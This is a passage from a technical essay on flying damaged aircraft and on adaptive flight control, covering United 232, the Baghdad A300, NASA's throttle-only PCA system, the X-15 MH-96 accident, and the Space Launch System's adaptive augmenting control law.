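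In 2007 John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported flights in which software froze one of the F-15's stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that control pitch and help with roll. Pilots then tried to fly in formation with another aircraft, with and without the network. The network generally improved the response in pitch, but in roll it tended to cause pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make each swing larger. The pilot and the network were both adapting to the aircraft while acting on the same controls. Close to the ground, such an oscillation could be worse than the sluggish response it replaced.

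When Lombaerts and colleagues wrote in 2010, no commercial or military aircraft in service used a reconfigurable system of this type, and no authority had certified one.

### What simulated damage cannot establish

Engineers choose which failures to simulate. The F-15's frozen tail surface existed only in software and could be switched off, while its wings, hydraulics and sensors were sound. The simulated Boeing 747 behaved only in the ways its engineers had programmed, which they had worked out over years from the record of the crash. Success in that simulation is good evidence that the controller can cope with that damage, but much weaker evidence that it can cope with damage nobody has yet seen.

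Lombaerts and colleagues also told the Delft pilots which failure was coming and when, in order to compare how the aircraft handled without the effects of surprise. In early tests, the reconfigurable controller had needed almost no help from the pilot at the moment of failure, whereas pilots with ordinary controls had struggled, so the briefing probably made the new controller's advantage look smaller than it was. But the briefing also meant that the trials did not measure how a surprised pilot and an adapting controller would work together.

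On American 191, a controller of the Delft type would have had about 20 seconds to learn how the damaged DC-10 handled, using whichever sensors still had power. Even if it had learned perfectly, it would have learned only how the aircraft behaved at the speeds it was flying. Above 159 knots the remaining controls could hold the wings level, so a model fitted at 172 knots would have shown a lopsided but controllable aircraft. The readings might have given no sign of the stall 13 knots below.

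## United 232 and the Baghdad A300, flown with the engines alone

The reconfigurable control tried on the simulated El Al aircraft needs control surfaces that still move. United Airlines flight 232 had none after its tail engine broke apart in 1989, and neither did a cargo Airbus after a missile hit it over Baghdad in 2003. Both crews steered with the engine throttles.

### United 232

On 19 July 1989, flight 232, a DC-10 with 296 people aboard, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Denver to Chicago when the fan disk of its tail engine burst. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) traces the burst to a fatigue crack that United's inspectors had missed. Fragments cut the lines of two of the three hydraulic systems, and the engine tore away parts of the third as it broke up. A DC-10's pilots cannot move the control surfaces without hydraulic power. The designers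 had given the aircraft three separate systems so that any one could keep it flying, but all three had lines or pumps near the tail engine.

The crew heard a bang at 15:16 and started the engine shutdown checklist, which was the right policy for the fault they could see. As they worked through it, the flight engineer noticed that the hydraulic gauges read zero. The aircraft entered a descending right turn, and the first officer reported that he could not control it. The captain, Al Haynes, took over and got no response either. He then reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings began to level.

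The crew of United 232 learned very quickly that their trained controls were useless, because the gauges and the aircraft's behaviour pointed to the same fault, whereas the crew of American 191 had only one ambiguous clue. They first tried to restore the old controls by lowering a small wind-driven generator that powers a spare hydraulic pump, but this did nothing because the hydraulic fluid was gone. Later they lowered the wheels with a backup lever that also unlocks the outer ailerons, hoping that some fluid was still trapped there, but the aircraft handled no better.

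Dennis Fitch, a United instructor travelling as a passenger, reached the cockpit at 15:29. Haynes sent him back to look at the wings, where no control surface was moving, and then handed over the throttles. Fitch held one in each hand because the aircraft kept pulling to the right and the two remaining engines needed different settings. The flight engineer dumped fuel, talked to the airline and later went to look at the tail. Haynes and the first officer kept working the dead controls until the end, in case they started responding again. That would have been a serious waste of attention with only two pilots, but it did little harm with Fitch on the throttles.

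The crew asked United's maintenance centre in San Francisco for help, but it could tell them nothing they did not already know. Its engineers were still assembling at 15:45, and a question about diverting to a longer runway in Nebraska reached the cockpit six minutes before the crash, too late to matter. Douglas (the manufacturer), the FAA and United had all considered a total hydraulic failure too unlikely to need a procedure. Fitch was much more useful than the experts on the radio because he could see and feel what the aircraft did, had his hands free, and had studied the 1985 crash of a Japanese Boeing 747 with the same problem and practised for it in a simulator.

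The aircraft ended up lined up with a closed runway at Sioux City, Iowa, about 2,000 feet shorter than the one the controllers had intended. Haynes accepted it rather than attempt another turn. Over the last 20 seconds the aircraft averaged 215 knots and sank at 1,620 feet per minute, against roughly 140 knots and 300 feet per minute in a normal landing. Eighteen seconds before impact Haynes called for the throttles to be closed, as a pilot would on an ordinary landing. Fitch refused, answering that they would lose the aircraft. At about 100 feet the nose and the right wing dropped, and the wing tip struck first. The aircraft broke up and burned, but 184 people survived. (The NTSB's official count of 111 dead leaves out a passenger who died 31 days later.)

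### Steering with thrust

If the left engine pushes harder than the right, the nose swings to the right. The aircraft then meets the air slightly sideways, and because its wings are swept back and angled upwards, this rolls it to the right. Once banked, it turns. Each step takes time. *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System* (Burcham, Maine and colleagues, 1996) gives figures for the MD-11, the DC-10's successor. Moving the throttles 10 degrees apart produced about 20,000 pounds more thrust on one side than the other, and the aircraft rolled at an average of 1.5 degrees per second. The engines took about a second to respond, and they respond much more slowly near idle.

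The total thrust of the engines controls climb and descent. Throttle changes have little effect on average speed, according to *Background and principles of throttles-only flight control*. An aircraft with its tail surfaces stuck keeps returning to its trim speed, the speed at which its lift balances its weight, so extra thrust mostly makes it climb. Flight 232's tail had stuck at a setting for cruising at 270 knots. Burning or dumping fuel and lowering the wheels usually reduce the trim speed, but the crew had no way to bring it down to a normal landing speed.

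When an aircraft is disturbed from its trim speed, it oscillates around that speed. If it slows a little, its wings produce too little lift, so it sinks and picks up speed. It overshoots the trim speed, the wings produce too much lift, and it climbs and slows again. This slow exchange of height and speed is called the phugoid. All aircraft have it, but a pilot with working elevators suppresses it without noticing.

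A simplified calculation shows how slow it is. Let V be the trim speed, u the excess over that speed, w the rate of climb and g the acceleration due to gravity. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a small excess u makes lift exceed weight by a fraction 2u/V, and

dw/dt = 2g·u/V

If thrust and drag balance, the aircraft can gain speed only by losing height, so

du/dt = −g·w/V

Together these equations describe an oscillation with the period

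T = √2·π·V/g

At 215 knots, or 111 metres per second, T is about 50 seconds. The NTSB gives about 60 for flight 232.

A pilot would naturally add power when the aircraft is sinking and reduce it when the aircraft is climbing, which works if the thrust takes effect soon enough. If the effect is delayed by τ, it removes energy from the oscillation in proportion to cos(2πτ/T), where T is the period. This becomes negative once τ exceeds a quarter of the period. With a period of 60 seconds, a correction reduces the swings if it takes effect within 15 seconds, but enlarges them if it takes between 15 and 45. According to the NTSB, thrust manoeuvres on flight 232 took as much as 20 to 40 seconds to take effect. Some of the effect comes sooner, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but it explains why a pilot who reacts sensibly to the aircraft's current motion can make things worse.

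The remedy is to act early. In an April 1990 letter, Douglas advised DC-10 operators to add power in short, sharp bursts just as the nose starts to come down, and to cut it as soon as the nose starts to rise. The nose starts to come down while the aircraft is still climbing, so the pilot has to add power during a climb and cut it during a descent, which takes some nerve near the ground. The pilot also has to keep the wings level with the same two throttles.

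### Whether crews could learn it

After the accident, the NTSB had airline captains, instructors and Douglas test pilots fly the damaged DC-10 in a simulator. They could control the speed, touchdown point, direction, attitude or rate of descent separately, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB called landing at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event". It concluded that pilots could not be trained for the manoeuvre and that the aircraft, though flyable, could not have landed successfully on a runway. It also judged that the crew had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations, and credited United's training in how crews share work and information.

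That general training taught the crew to use everyone available, which helped with a failure nobody had foreseen. The NTSB's verdict also concerns a successful landing, but most of those aboard survived an unsuccessful one. Some instruction in throttle technique might still improve the odds of reaching an airport, and NASA later published some, including *Manual Manipulation of Engine Throttles for Emergency Flight Control* (Burcham, Fullerton and Maine, 2004).

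In its letter, Douglas advises pilots to consider staying in the air, if the structure seems sound, to reach a better landing site and practise an approach at altitude. Flight 232's crew might have done this, but they felt the airframe vibrating, saw damage to the tail and decided to land quickly. The decision is hard to fault, because they could not know whether the tail would hold, and even pilots who knew the problem didn't land reliably in the simulator.

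The FAA focused on the hydraulics, requiring DC-10 operators to fit a valve by July 1991 that closes when fluid in the third system runs low, sealing off the lines in the tail. After the same damage, a crew would keep some ailerons and could still adjust the stabilizer, at half the normal rate. The stabilizer matters most because adjusting it lets the pilot lower the trim speed. The earlier calculation favoured this kind of fallback, which still works after the change.

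### The Baghdad A300

On 22 November 2003 a surface-to-air missile struck the left wing of an Airbus A300 freighter at about 8,000 feet, shortly after take-off from Baghdad. The wing caught fire, fuel poured out, and all three hydraulic systems lost pressure. The aircraft went into a steep phugoid, and Captain Éric Gennotte, First Officer Steeve Michielsen and Flight Engineer Mario Rofail had only the throttles to control it.

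The crew spent about ten minutes experimenting until they could manage turns, climbs and descents. Rofail lowered the wheels early, letting them fall under their own weight, and the extra drag slowed and steadied the aircraft. On the final approach they drifted off line and switched to a shorter parallel runway. At about 400 feet turbulence dropped the right wing, and they levelled it with thrust. They kept the power on until touchdown because closing the throttles could have driven the nose or a wing into the ground. The aircraft landed too fast, ran off the paved surface and stopped in soft ground after about 1,000 metres, but nobody was hurt.

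The A300 crew had several advantages over the crew at Sioux City. The missile had damaged a wing but left the tail intact. It hit while the aircraft was climbing away from an airport, so the tail had probably stuck at a setting for a lower speed than the DC-10's cruise. The crew were also lucky that their wing dropped at 400 feet, which left time to recover. When flight 232's wing dropped at 100 feet, it was less than four seconds from the ground at its rate of descent, too late for any engine correction to take full effect. Nobody can say how much of the better result came from the crew's handling and how much from these advantages. But the landing does show that the NTSB's finding about one damaged DC-10 shouldn't be generalized to every airliner without hydraulics.

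### Giving the throttles to a computer

Engineers at NASA's Dryden centre in California developed a system called Propulsion Controlled Aircraft (PCA), which leaves the choice of path to the pilot and gives the throttle work to a computer. On the MD-11 the pilot used the ordinary autopilot knobs, one for the direction over the ground and one for the angle of climb or descent. The system then worked as follows:

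- For turning, the computer compared the chosen direction with the measured one and converted the error into a bank angle of at most 20 degrees. It set a difference in thrust to reach that angle, using measured roll and yaw rates to damp the aircraft's side-to-side swaying.
- For climbing and descending, it compared the chosen path angle with the measured one and changed the thrust of both wing engines together. It also used the rate at which the nose was rising or falling, which damped the phugoid.

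In one test the pilot asked for a 2-degree descent. The computer cut both engines sharply, then almost immediately began to restore power because the nose was already moving. The aircraft reached the new path in about seven seconds and overshot by roughly a quarter. Douglas recommended that pilots correct early in this way, and the computer did so continuously, using measurements.

Burcham, Maine and colleagues (1999) report in *Simulator Evaluation of Simplified Propulsion-Only Emergency Flight Control Systems on Transport Aircraft* that pilots working the throttles by hand could hold path and direction to within 2 to 4 degrees, while PCA typically held the path to within half a degree and the direction to within one. At 175 knots, each degree of error in the path changes the rate of descent by about 5 feet per second. A 4-degree error therefore adds about 20 feet per second at touchdown,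 enough to wreck the aircraft, while a half-degree error is easy to survive.

| | Rate of descent (feet per second) | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 232, by hand | 27, averaged over the last 20 seconds | Start of the runway, wing first |
| Boeing 747 simulator, by hand | 58 | One mile short |
| MD-11, first PCA landing | 4.5 | 25 feet left of the centreline |
| MD-11, second PCA landing | 4 | On the centreline |
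| MD-11, PCA following the landing beams | 5 | 1 foot from the centreline |

The 747 pilot was an experienced test pilot making a first attempt with throttles alone. On the first MD-11 landing, the aircraft was sinking at up to 8 feet per second at 30 feet, and the safety pilot moved the elevators slightly to slow the descent. The second landing needed no help, even though a rising air current tipped the aircraft 9 degrees at 100 feet.

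The pilots had more trouble with direction. The aircraft responded so slowly that in turbulence they needed three or four approaches before they could line up consistently. A crew in a real emergency might get only one, so the engineers connected PCA to the radio beams of the airport's instrument landing system. PCA then landed the MD-11 twice with nobody touching the controls, and on the second landing the aircraft was descending at less than 2 feet per second when it touched down.

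Simulator tests of a cheaper version, for aircraft without fully digital engine controls, show how much the steering matters. The computer controlled climb and descent through the existing automatic throttle, and the pilot steered by hand. In 32 approaches in the MD-11 simulator, Burcham and colleagues counted only five safe landings with no damage. Many others came down on or near the runway and might well have been survivable. On one approach, the distracted pilot held a throttle correction for about 15 seconds, and the aircraft came down some 300 feet to the side of the runway. Most of the approaches were flown by a private pilot who had few flying hours but long practice at throttle control, so airline pilots might do somewhat better or worse.

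The MD-11 flights were easier than a real emergency in important ways. Before letting go of the controls, the pilots had extended the flaps and set the stabilizer for an approach at about 175 knots. A crew that loses its hydraulics while cruising can do neither. In simulations of a 747 in that situation, the approach speed was about 235 knots and the aircraft had no brakes.

NASA turned off all the MD-11's hydraulics in flight, but only at altitude. The ailerons floated upwards, as expected, but the aircraft slowed down when the simulator had predicted it would speed up. It came so close to its minimum speed that the crew switched one hydraulic system back on to reset the stabilizer. With the hydraulics off again, PCA flew the aircraft normally through turns and a practice descent. So there is good evidence that PCA can control an aircraft without hydraulics, and weaker evidence that it can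 land one after real damage.

### The F-15 and its simulator

NASA had already landed an F-15 fighter with PCA. On paper, the F-15 looks well suited to throttle control because its engines, though close together, are very powerful for its weight. *Using Engine Thrust for Emergency Flight Control* (Burcham, Maine and colleagues, 1998) reports that a full difference in thrust, without afterburners, rolls it at 15 to 18 degrees per second at 200 knots. The MD-11 rolls at about 8 degrees per second at 150 knots.

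An early study, *A Preliminary Investigation of the Use of Throttles for Emergency Flight Control* (Burcham, Fullerton and colleagues, 1991), combined flights with piloted simulations. Pilots could land the F-15 simulator by hand after some practice, but manual approaches in the real aircraft were much harder. Ed Kolano reports in Flightglobal that NASA test pilot Gordon Fullerton needed practice even to control the F-15 safely in cruising flight, and that a safe manual landing seemed unlikely. With PCA, the same aircraft landed safely without moving its control surfaces.

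The engine inlets probably explain much of the gap. A jet engine creates drag as it takes in air, and the drag grows when the pilot opens the throttle. On an airliner, each engine hangs in a pod with its inlet directly in front of its nozzle, so the drag and the thrust act along nearly the same line. On many fighters, the inlets are further from the centreline than the engines, so the extra drag acts further out than the extra thrust and cancels part of the turn. The drag also acts along the direction of flight, while the thrust acts along the engine's axis, so their combined effect changes as the aircraft pitches or slips sideways. Fighters are also less stable than airliners.

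Burcham and colleagues explained in 1998 that normal flight controls hide these effects so well that pilots may not know of them and simulators may leave them out. A simulator can therefore match an aircraft closely under its usual controls and still mispredict how it behaves without them. An agent that practices its fallback in a simulator faces the same risk, because the fallback may depend on effects that didn't matter while the main policy was working.

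Computers can have the same problem. An early PCA design for the MD-11 worked well on a simplified model of the aircraft but poorly in the full simulator, mainly because real engines do not respond in proportion to the throttle. The engineers found the problem before the flight tests, in time to fix it.

### The crews who did not land

Flight 232 and the Baghdad A300 are famous because people survived. In their 1999 report, Burcham and colleagues count at least ten aircraft in 25 years whose crews resorted to engine thrust after major control failures. Most crashed, and more than 1,100 people died. (Their 1998 paper puts the deaths above 1,200, while Aviation Today's *Safety Throttles Only Aircraft Control* (2004) gives 1,098.)

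Four airliners that lost all their hydraulics show how much the results varied:

| | Survivors | People aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Air Lines 123, Boeing 747, 1985 | 4 | 524 |
| United 232, DC-10, 1989 | 184 | 296 |
| Baikal Airlines 130, Tupolev Tu-154, 1994 | 0 | 124 |
| Baghdad A300, 2003 | 3 | 3 |

Across the four flights, 191 of the 947 people aboard survived, 184 of them on flight 232. Only the Baghdad crew landed without a death. Four cases are too few to give a success rate, and the damage differed greatly. Japan Air Lines 123 had lost most of its tail fin, and an engine fire had destroyed the Tupolev's hydraulic lines. The Japanese crew stayed in the air for 32 minutes by using differences in engine power. They may have improvised as well as Haynes and Fitch did, but in an aircraft that nobody could have landed.

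Crews who kept some working controls get less attention. The NTSB lists a Boeing 747 in 1971 and a Lockheed L-1011 in 1981 that each lost three of four hydraulic systems. Both landed safely using the fourth, though the L-1011's crew also steered by running the engines at different power.

The crews in the table were still right to improvise. If staying with dead controls means certain death, it is better to switch immediately to a fallback that works one time in five. Switching to that fallback would be a mistake if the trained controls still gave an even chance of survival. These recoveries are therefore little help in deciding when an agent should leave a policy that still partly works, and they are a poor reason for designers to count on improvisation as a safety measure.

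The same caution applies when people use the death toll to argue for PCA, because the toll is an upper limit on the lives the system could have saved in those accidents. It probably includes the 346 people on Turkish Airlines flight 981, a DC-10 that dived into a forest near Paris in 1974 after its cargo door failed. The captain called for more speed to bring the nose up, and the aircraft had begun to level out when it hit the trees, but it was too low for any computer to have saved it.

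No airliner in service is known to carry PCA today, mainly because of the modifications it needs. In 2004 David Hayes of the US pilots' union, a supporter, told Aviation Today that it would take a few hundred lines of code and cost less than filling the aircraft's tanks. That estimate seems to leave out much of the work of proving the system safe. The MD-11's engine controllers normally let the flight computer adjust their power setting by only about 5%, but PCA needed the full range. A faulty computer with that much authority could mishandle the engines of an undamaged aircraft, so the harm it might do on millions of ordinary flights has to be weighed against PCA's benefit in a failure that almost never happens.

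## How far the X-15 and the Space Launch System could adapt themselves

Any adaptive controller can do harm when nothing is wrong, because it can change a correct setting. NASA has flown two adaptive controllers that measure how the vehicle responds and raise or lower one gain for each axis. On the X-15 rocket plane, the gain rose as far as stability allowed, and the controller was running when the aircraft broke up in 1967, killing its pilot. On the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for NASA's Artemis moon missions, the gain can only scale a conventional controller's commands within set limits, and it returns to normal when the trouble ends.

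### The MH-96

An X-15 flight lasted about 12 minutes. A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at 45,000 feet, and the X-15's rocket carried it to the edge of space before it glided home. A small movement of the tail surfaces turned the aircraft sharply in dense air but did almost nothing at the top of the climb, so pilots steered there with small thrusters. In two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains, which set how far the surfaces moved to correct a given error. The third, X-15-3, had a Honeywell control system, the MH-96, that set the gains itself.

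NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the method. The pilot used the stick to set a desired rate of pitch or roll, and a simple model calculated how an ideal aircraft would build up to that rate. The controller multiplied the difference between the ideal and actual rates by a factor called the gain and used the result to move the control surfaces. A higher gain kept the aircraft closer to the model, up to a critical gain at which the corrections overshot and the surfaces began to oscillate. A device called the gain changer measured this oscillation and raised the gain until the oscillation exceeded a preset size, then lowered it. The controller therefore needed no readings of air pressure and no accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

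Over 65 flights, X-15-3 responded to the stick in nearly the same way at almost every speed and height. In a simulator, engineers altered the X-15's aerodynamics until nobody could fly it unaided, and the MH-96 still made it acceptable to pilots. The MH-96 helped most during reentry, when its high gain damped the aircraft's oscillations before the air thickened. With fixed gains, pilots were often still dealing with oscillations as the forces built up. In most other phases of flight, pilots rated the MH-96 and the fixed-gain system about the same.

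The MH-96 also masked faults. Ten electronic failures occurred in the 65 flights, and the pilots noticed one. That helps a busy pilot, but the controller also removed useful cues. The nose no longer dropped when the aircraft slowed, and lowering the landing gear no longer changed how it flew. Some pilots trimmed the nose down before landing to get back some feeling of speed through the stick. The Delft controller later hid the loss of control from pilots in much the same way.

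The gain was seldom exactly at its critical value. During descent, slack in the control linkages hid the oscillation, so the gain stayed at its maximum after the air had thickened. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could cause false alarms, because they contained some of the frequencies that the gain changer measured. The gain then fell even though the controller was not oscillating.

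The slow tail surfaces, which could move no faster than 26 degrees per second, caused the most serious trouble. Swinging 5 degrees either side of centre once a second requires a speed of 31 degrees per second at the midpoint, so the surfaces would fall behind such a command. Late corrections can reinforce an oscillation, as they did with the throttles on United 232. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and NASA describes two flights on which a pitch command used up all their movement and the pilot briefly lost control in roll. In these incidents, large, slow signals saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation signal, so the gain rose past its critical value when it should have fallen.

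### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 up for its 65th flight with a full list of experiments. In 2014, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, by Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, described the accident on that flight as the only fatal one to the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The timeline here, in minutes and seconds after launch, comes from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

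| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Electrical arcing begins at about 90,000 feet |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 1:27 | Adams switches the main attitude display to another mode |
| 1:33 to 1:53 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment, and the nose starts drifting right |
| 2:21 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers, which resist unwanted rotation |
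| 2:44 | Ground control reports the top of the climb, at about 261,000 feet |
| 2:58 | Adams switches to direct control of the thrusters |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 starts driving the tail surfaces back and forth at full speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

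The arcing came from the motor of a probe in the right wing-tip pod, which had not flown at high altitude before. NASA had not required environmental tests for this kind of experimental equipment. The disturbance left Adams without reliable control for nearly three minutes, and the MH-96's design probably made this worse. The thrusters came on automatically only when the gain was high, which normally meant the air was thin. Electrical noise could lower the gain and so shut the thrusters off. NASA describes an instance in which noise degraded this automatic control so badly that the pilot switched to the manual thrusters.

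Adams then had to control the aircraft using an attitude indicator that he could misread. It had a normal mode and a precision mode, which pilots used only occasionally. Barshi and colleagues find that Adams's thruster commands fitted the normal mode while the indicator was in the precision mode. A pilot who does this can increase an error while apparently correcting it. Adams also left the drift to the right uncorrected when he switched to the manual thrusters, and he forgot to disengage the MH-96, which the procedure required. Barshi and colleagues think disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. They attribute these mistakes largely to a very high workload.

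The accident board suspected that Adams was prone to vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected the boost phase or the experiments, but this does not rule out disorientation later in the flight. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the board's recommendations included medical screening for vertigo and a heading indicator for the control room.

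The heading indicator would probably have been more useful on this flight. All the data reaching the ground became erratic one minute after launch, altitude and speed disagreed with the radar, and one controller noticed unusually large control movements. Adams had reported the warning lights and the failed dampers. Yet the flight controller kept telling him that the heading was good, even 15 seconds after acknowledging the damper failure. This was escalation in the sense used earlier. The people it reached had more evidence than Adams and time to use it, but none of them made a decision. Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had called off the mission at the clear signs of malfunction.

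### Whether adaptation caused the crash

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, argue that the crash may have come from the way the MH-96 and the aircraft's dynamics affected each other, and propose a modern adaptive controller to replace the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, an earlier version of the work, describes simulations of both controllers. The simulations represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the flight. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and spun, and the controller's gain began to oscillate.

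With the modern controller, the simulated aircraft completed its flight despite the same fault. This controller builds on a conventional one with settings for ten points along the route, and it adjusts many parameters rather than one gain per axis. It also calculates how much of the tracking error comes from a control surface reaching its stop and adapts only to the rest, since a higher gain cannot move a surface past its stop.

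Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with their controller, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. They had no recorded data from the crash, and the 80% loss is their assumption about what the arcing did. The loss in their simulation was permanent, whereas the real disturbance stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. Their simulated aircraft never came out of its spin, although the real one did. They used a simple control program in place of the pilot, so the simulation cannot reproduce a misread display. They describe a limit on how far the tail surfaces could move but none on how fast.

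Jeb Orr has studied the accident from NASA's side, and his account has changed. In 2012 Orr and VanZwieten wrote in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* that saturation in the gain changer contributed to the loss. In 2014 an analysis by Barshi, Orr and colleagues found that arcing set off the accident and that the MH-96's tendency to oscillate contributed to it. In 2017 Orr and colleagues concluded that adaptation was not a causal factor. They blamed a design error in the structural filters, which made the control loop oscillate once the actuators reached their maximum speed.

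NASA's 1971 report gives some support to the filter explanation. Shortly before the MH-96 first flew, engineers learned that the X-15's ordinary control system could make the tail surfaces vibrate. The MH-96 had much higher gains, so they added a filter that removed signals near the vibration frequency. The filter also delayed signals at lower frequencies, which caused oscillations on the test rig, so the engineers settled on a compromise with lower gains. An actuator moving at its maximum speed adds more delay, which grows with the size of the swings. A control loop that is stable for small swings can therefore be unstable for large ones, such as those of an aircraft that has just come out of a spin.

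Orr's 2017 account seems the better explanation for the last 17 seconds of the flight. If it is right, a fixed controller with the same filters and actuators would have oscillated too. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) used reconstructed flight data that Dydek and colleagues did not have. Both sides have an interest in the answer. Dydek and colleagues were proposing a replacement controller. In *NASA's First Hypersonic Research Aircraft*, Orr lists himself as technical lead of the 2014 accident review and as a flight control specialist for the SLS, whose adaptive controller descends from the MH-96.

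Even so, the 2017 finding doesn't show that the MH-96's design was sound. The gain changer was meant to stop this kind of oscillation, but it didn't. Earlier in the flight, electrical noise had caused the gain to fall, which probably contributed to Adams losing the use of the thrusters. A controller that always adjusts toward the highest stable gain also leaves very little margin if its designers have underestimated a delay.

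### Why adapting can make a system unstable

An adaptive controller adds a second feedback loop, from the system's behaviour to the controller's settings, and this loop can be unstable even if the ordinary one is sound. Speed is one reason. Suppose a machine's output follows changes in the gain only after two successive lags of one second each, and the controller changes the gain at g times the present error. The behaviour of the gain then depends on the equation

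s³ + 2s² + s + g = 0

and disturbances die away only if g is below 2. With faster adaptation, the controller keeps raising the gain while the effect of earlier increases is still on its way. The gain overshoots, comes down too far, and swings more widely each time. Brian Anderson discusses this weakness in one of the earliest adaptive schemes, the MIT rule, in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and Their Resolution* (2005).

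Slow adaptation can fail too, if the designers' model of the machine leaves something out. In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed this with an example that caused a long argument among control theorists. The controller's designer believes that the machine is 2/(s + 1), which stays stable under any positive feedback gain k. The real machine has some additional fast dynamics, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which hardly show in ordinary use. With both parts included, stability depends on

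s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

and the machine is stable only while k is below about 17.

At the time, theorists' proofs of stability covered only the simple machine, so they put no ceiling on k. In a simplified version of Rohrs's example, the controller is meant to hold the output y at zero and raises k at the rate y². Suppose a small disturbance adds a ripple of amplitude 0.1 to the output, at the frequency where the real machine is most vulnerable (about 2.6 cycles per second). The ripple averages zero, but its square averages 0.005, so k slowly rises. As k rises, the machine amplifies the ripple, which makes k rise faster. Starting from 1, k reaches 17 after about 16 minutes, and the machine appears to be working well until shortly before then.

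Anderson attributes such failures partly to limits on what the controller can learn from its data. Adaptation is safest when it is slow compared with the machine's own response and when the signals vary enough to identify the settings. If a machine runs quietly for a long time, many different settings fit the data equally well, and the controller's settings can drift until they become unstable. The machine then oscillates violently, which provides the missing information and lets the controller recover, though the drift may begin again. The Delft controller had a milder form of this problem because it could identify the damage only if the ailerons moved.

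Engineers can remedy this by putting hard limits on the settings, slowing the adaptation, stopping it when errors are small, or adding leakage, a steady pull back towards known values. In the ripple example, a leakage term of 0.05(k − 1) would hold k at about 1.1. *L1 adaptive control* describes a design intended to keep adaptation fast without giving up robustness. The SLS engineers chose limits and leakage.

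### A controller that returns to its baseline

The SLS has a conventional controller whose settings follow a schedule that engineers calculate before the flight. Sensors measure the rocket's attitude, and the controller steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. On its own, it handles the variations that the engineers expect. Adaptive augmenting control (AAC) multiplies the controller's commands by a number k, which is normally 1. In *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023) say AAC is meant for errors that nobody expected, and they give examples of rockets it might have saved. One was a Conestoga rocket that failed in 1995 because its designers got the frequency of a structural vibration wrong. Its controller reacted to the vibration by moving the nozzle back and forth until the hydraulic fluid ran out.

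The designers gave AAC three objectives:

- Change as little as possible while the conventional controller is performing acceptably.
- Raise the gain when the rocket strays far from the motion that a reference model predicts.
- Lower the gain when rapid activity in the nozzle commands suggests that the controller is shaking the structure or the fuel.

The Space Launch System's engineers summed up their approach to adaptive control as "do no harm". Their controller, AAC, keeps its gain near 1 unless there is a reason to change it, and returns it there when the reason has passed. The X-15's MH-96, by contrast, raised its gain on every flight until it reached the edge of stability.

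Orr and VanZwieten give the original update law. The multiplier has a fixed part of 0.5 and an adjustable part kₐ, so k = 0.5 + kₐ, and kₐ changes at the rate

dkₐ/dt = a·e²·(1.5 − kₐ)/1.5 − α·kₐ·y − β·(k − 1)

Here e is the tracking error, calculated as half the attitude error plus the rate at which that error is growing, in radians and seconds. The controller produces the vibration signal y by filtering the slow steering movements out of the nozzle command, then squaring and smoothing what remains. The last term is the leakage. Orr and VanZwieten used a = 500, α = 50,000 and β = 0.05 in their simulations.

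The law itself keeps k between 0.5 and 2. The first term shrinks to zero as k approaches 2, where kₐ is 1.5. Near the lower limit, where kₐ approaches zero, the vibration term vanishes and the leakage pushes k upward.

Suppose a gust leaves the rocket 0.02 radians (about 1.1 degrees) from where it should be, with the error growing by 0.01 radians per second. Then e is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.02, and a·e² is 0.2. At k = 1, kₐ is 0.5, so the first term is 0.2 × 1/1.5 = 0.13. The other terms are zero, so the multiplier initially rises by 0.13 per second. If e stayed the same, k would stop rising at 1.73, where the first term equals the leakage. In flight, e should shrink as the stronger commands bring the rocket back.

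If the nozzle command then starts to oscillate by a sixth of a degree either side of its proper value, y is about 0.000004 and α·y is about 0.2. The table shows where k would settle if each condition lasted.

| Tracking error (e) | Vibration | k settles at |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | None | 1.73 |
| 0.02 | A sixth of a degree | 1.09 |
| None | A sixth of a degree | 0.60 |

When both problems occur together, the terms nearly cancel and the multiplier k stays close to 1. That may be the best compromise available, but neither problem gets the response it would get alone. After the problems end, the leakage closes about 63% of the remaining gap between k and 1 every 20 seconds, so a multiplier of 0.60 returns to 0.85 after 20 seconds and 0.98 after a minute.

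Engineers later simplified the law. Wall, Orr and VanZwieten (2014), in *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe explicit limits of 0.5 and 2.0 on k and a more even response between them. For the version that flew, VanZwieten and colleagues give an approximate form with the same three influences:

(1/c)·dk/dt = Kₑ·yₑ − Kₛ·yₛ − (k − 1)

Here yₑ is the signal from the tracking error, yₛ is the signal from vibration, Kₑ and Kₛ are fixed weights, and c sets how quickly k can change. The flown version limits the signal that drives k and then smooths it, partly to stop k from bouncing between its limits.

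### What the limits cost

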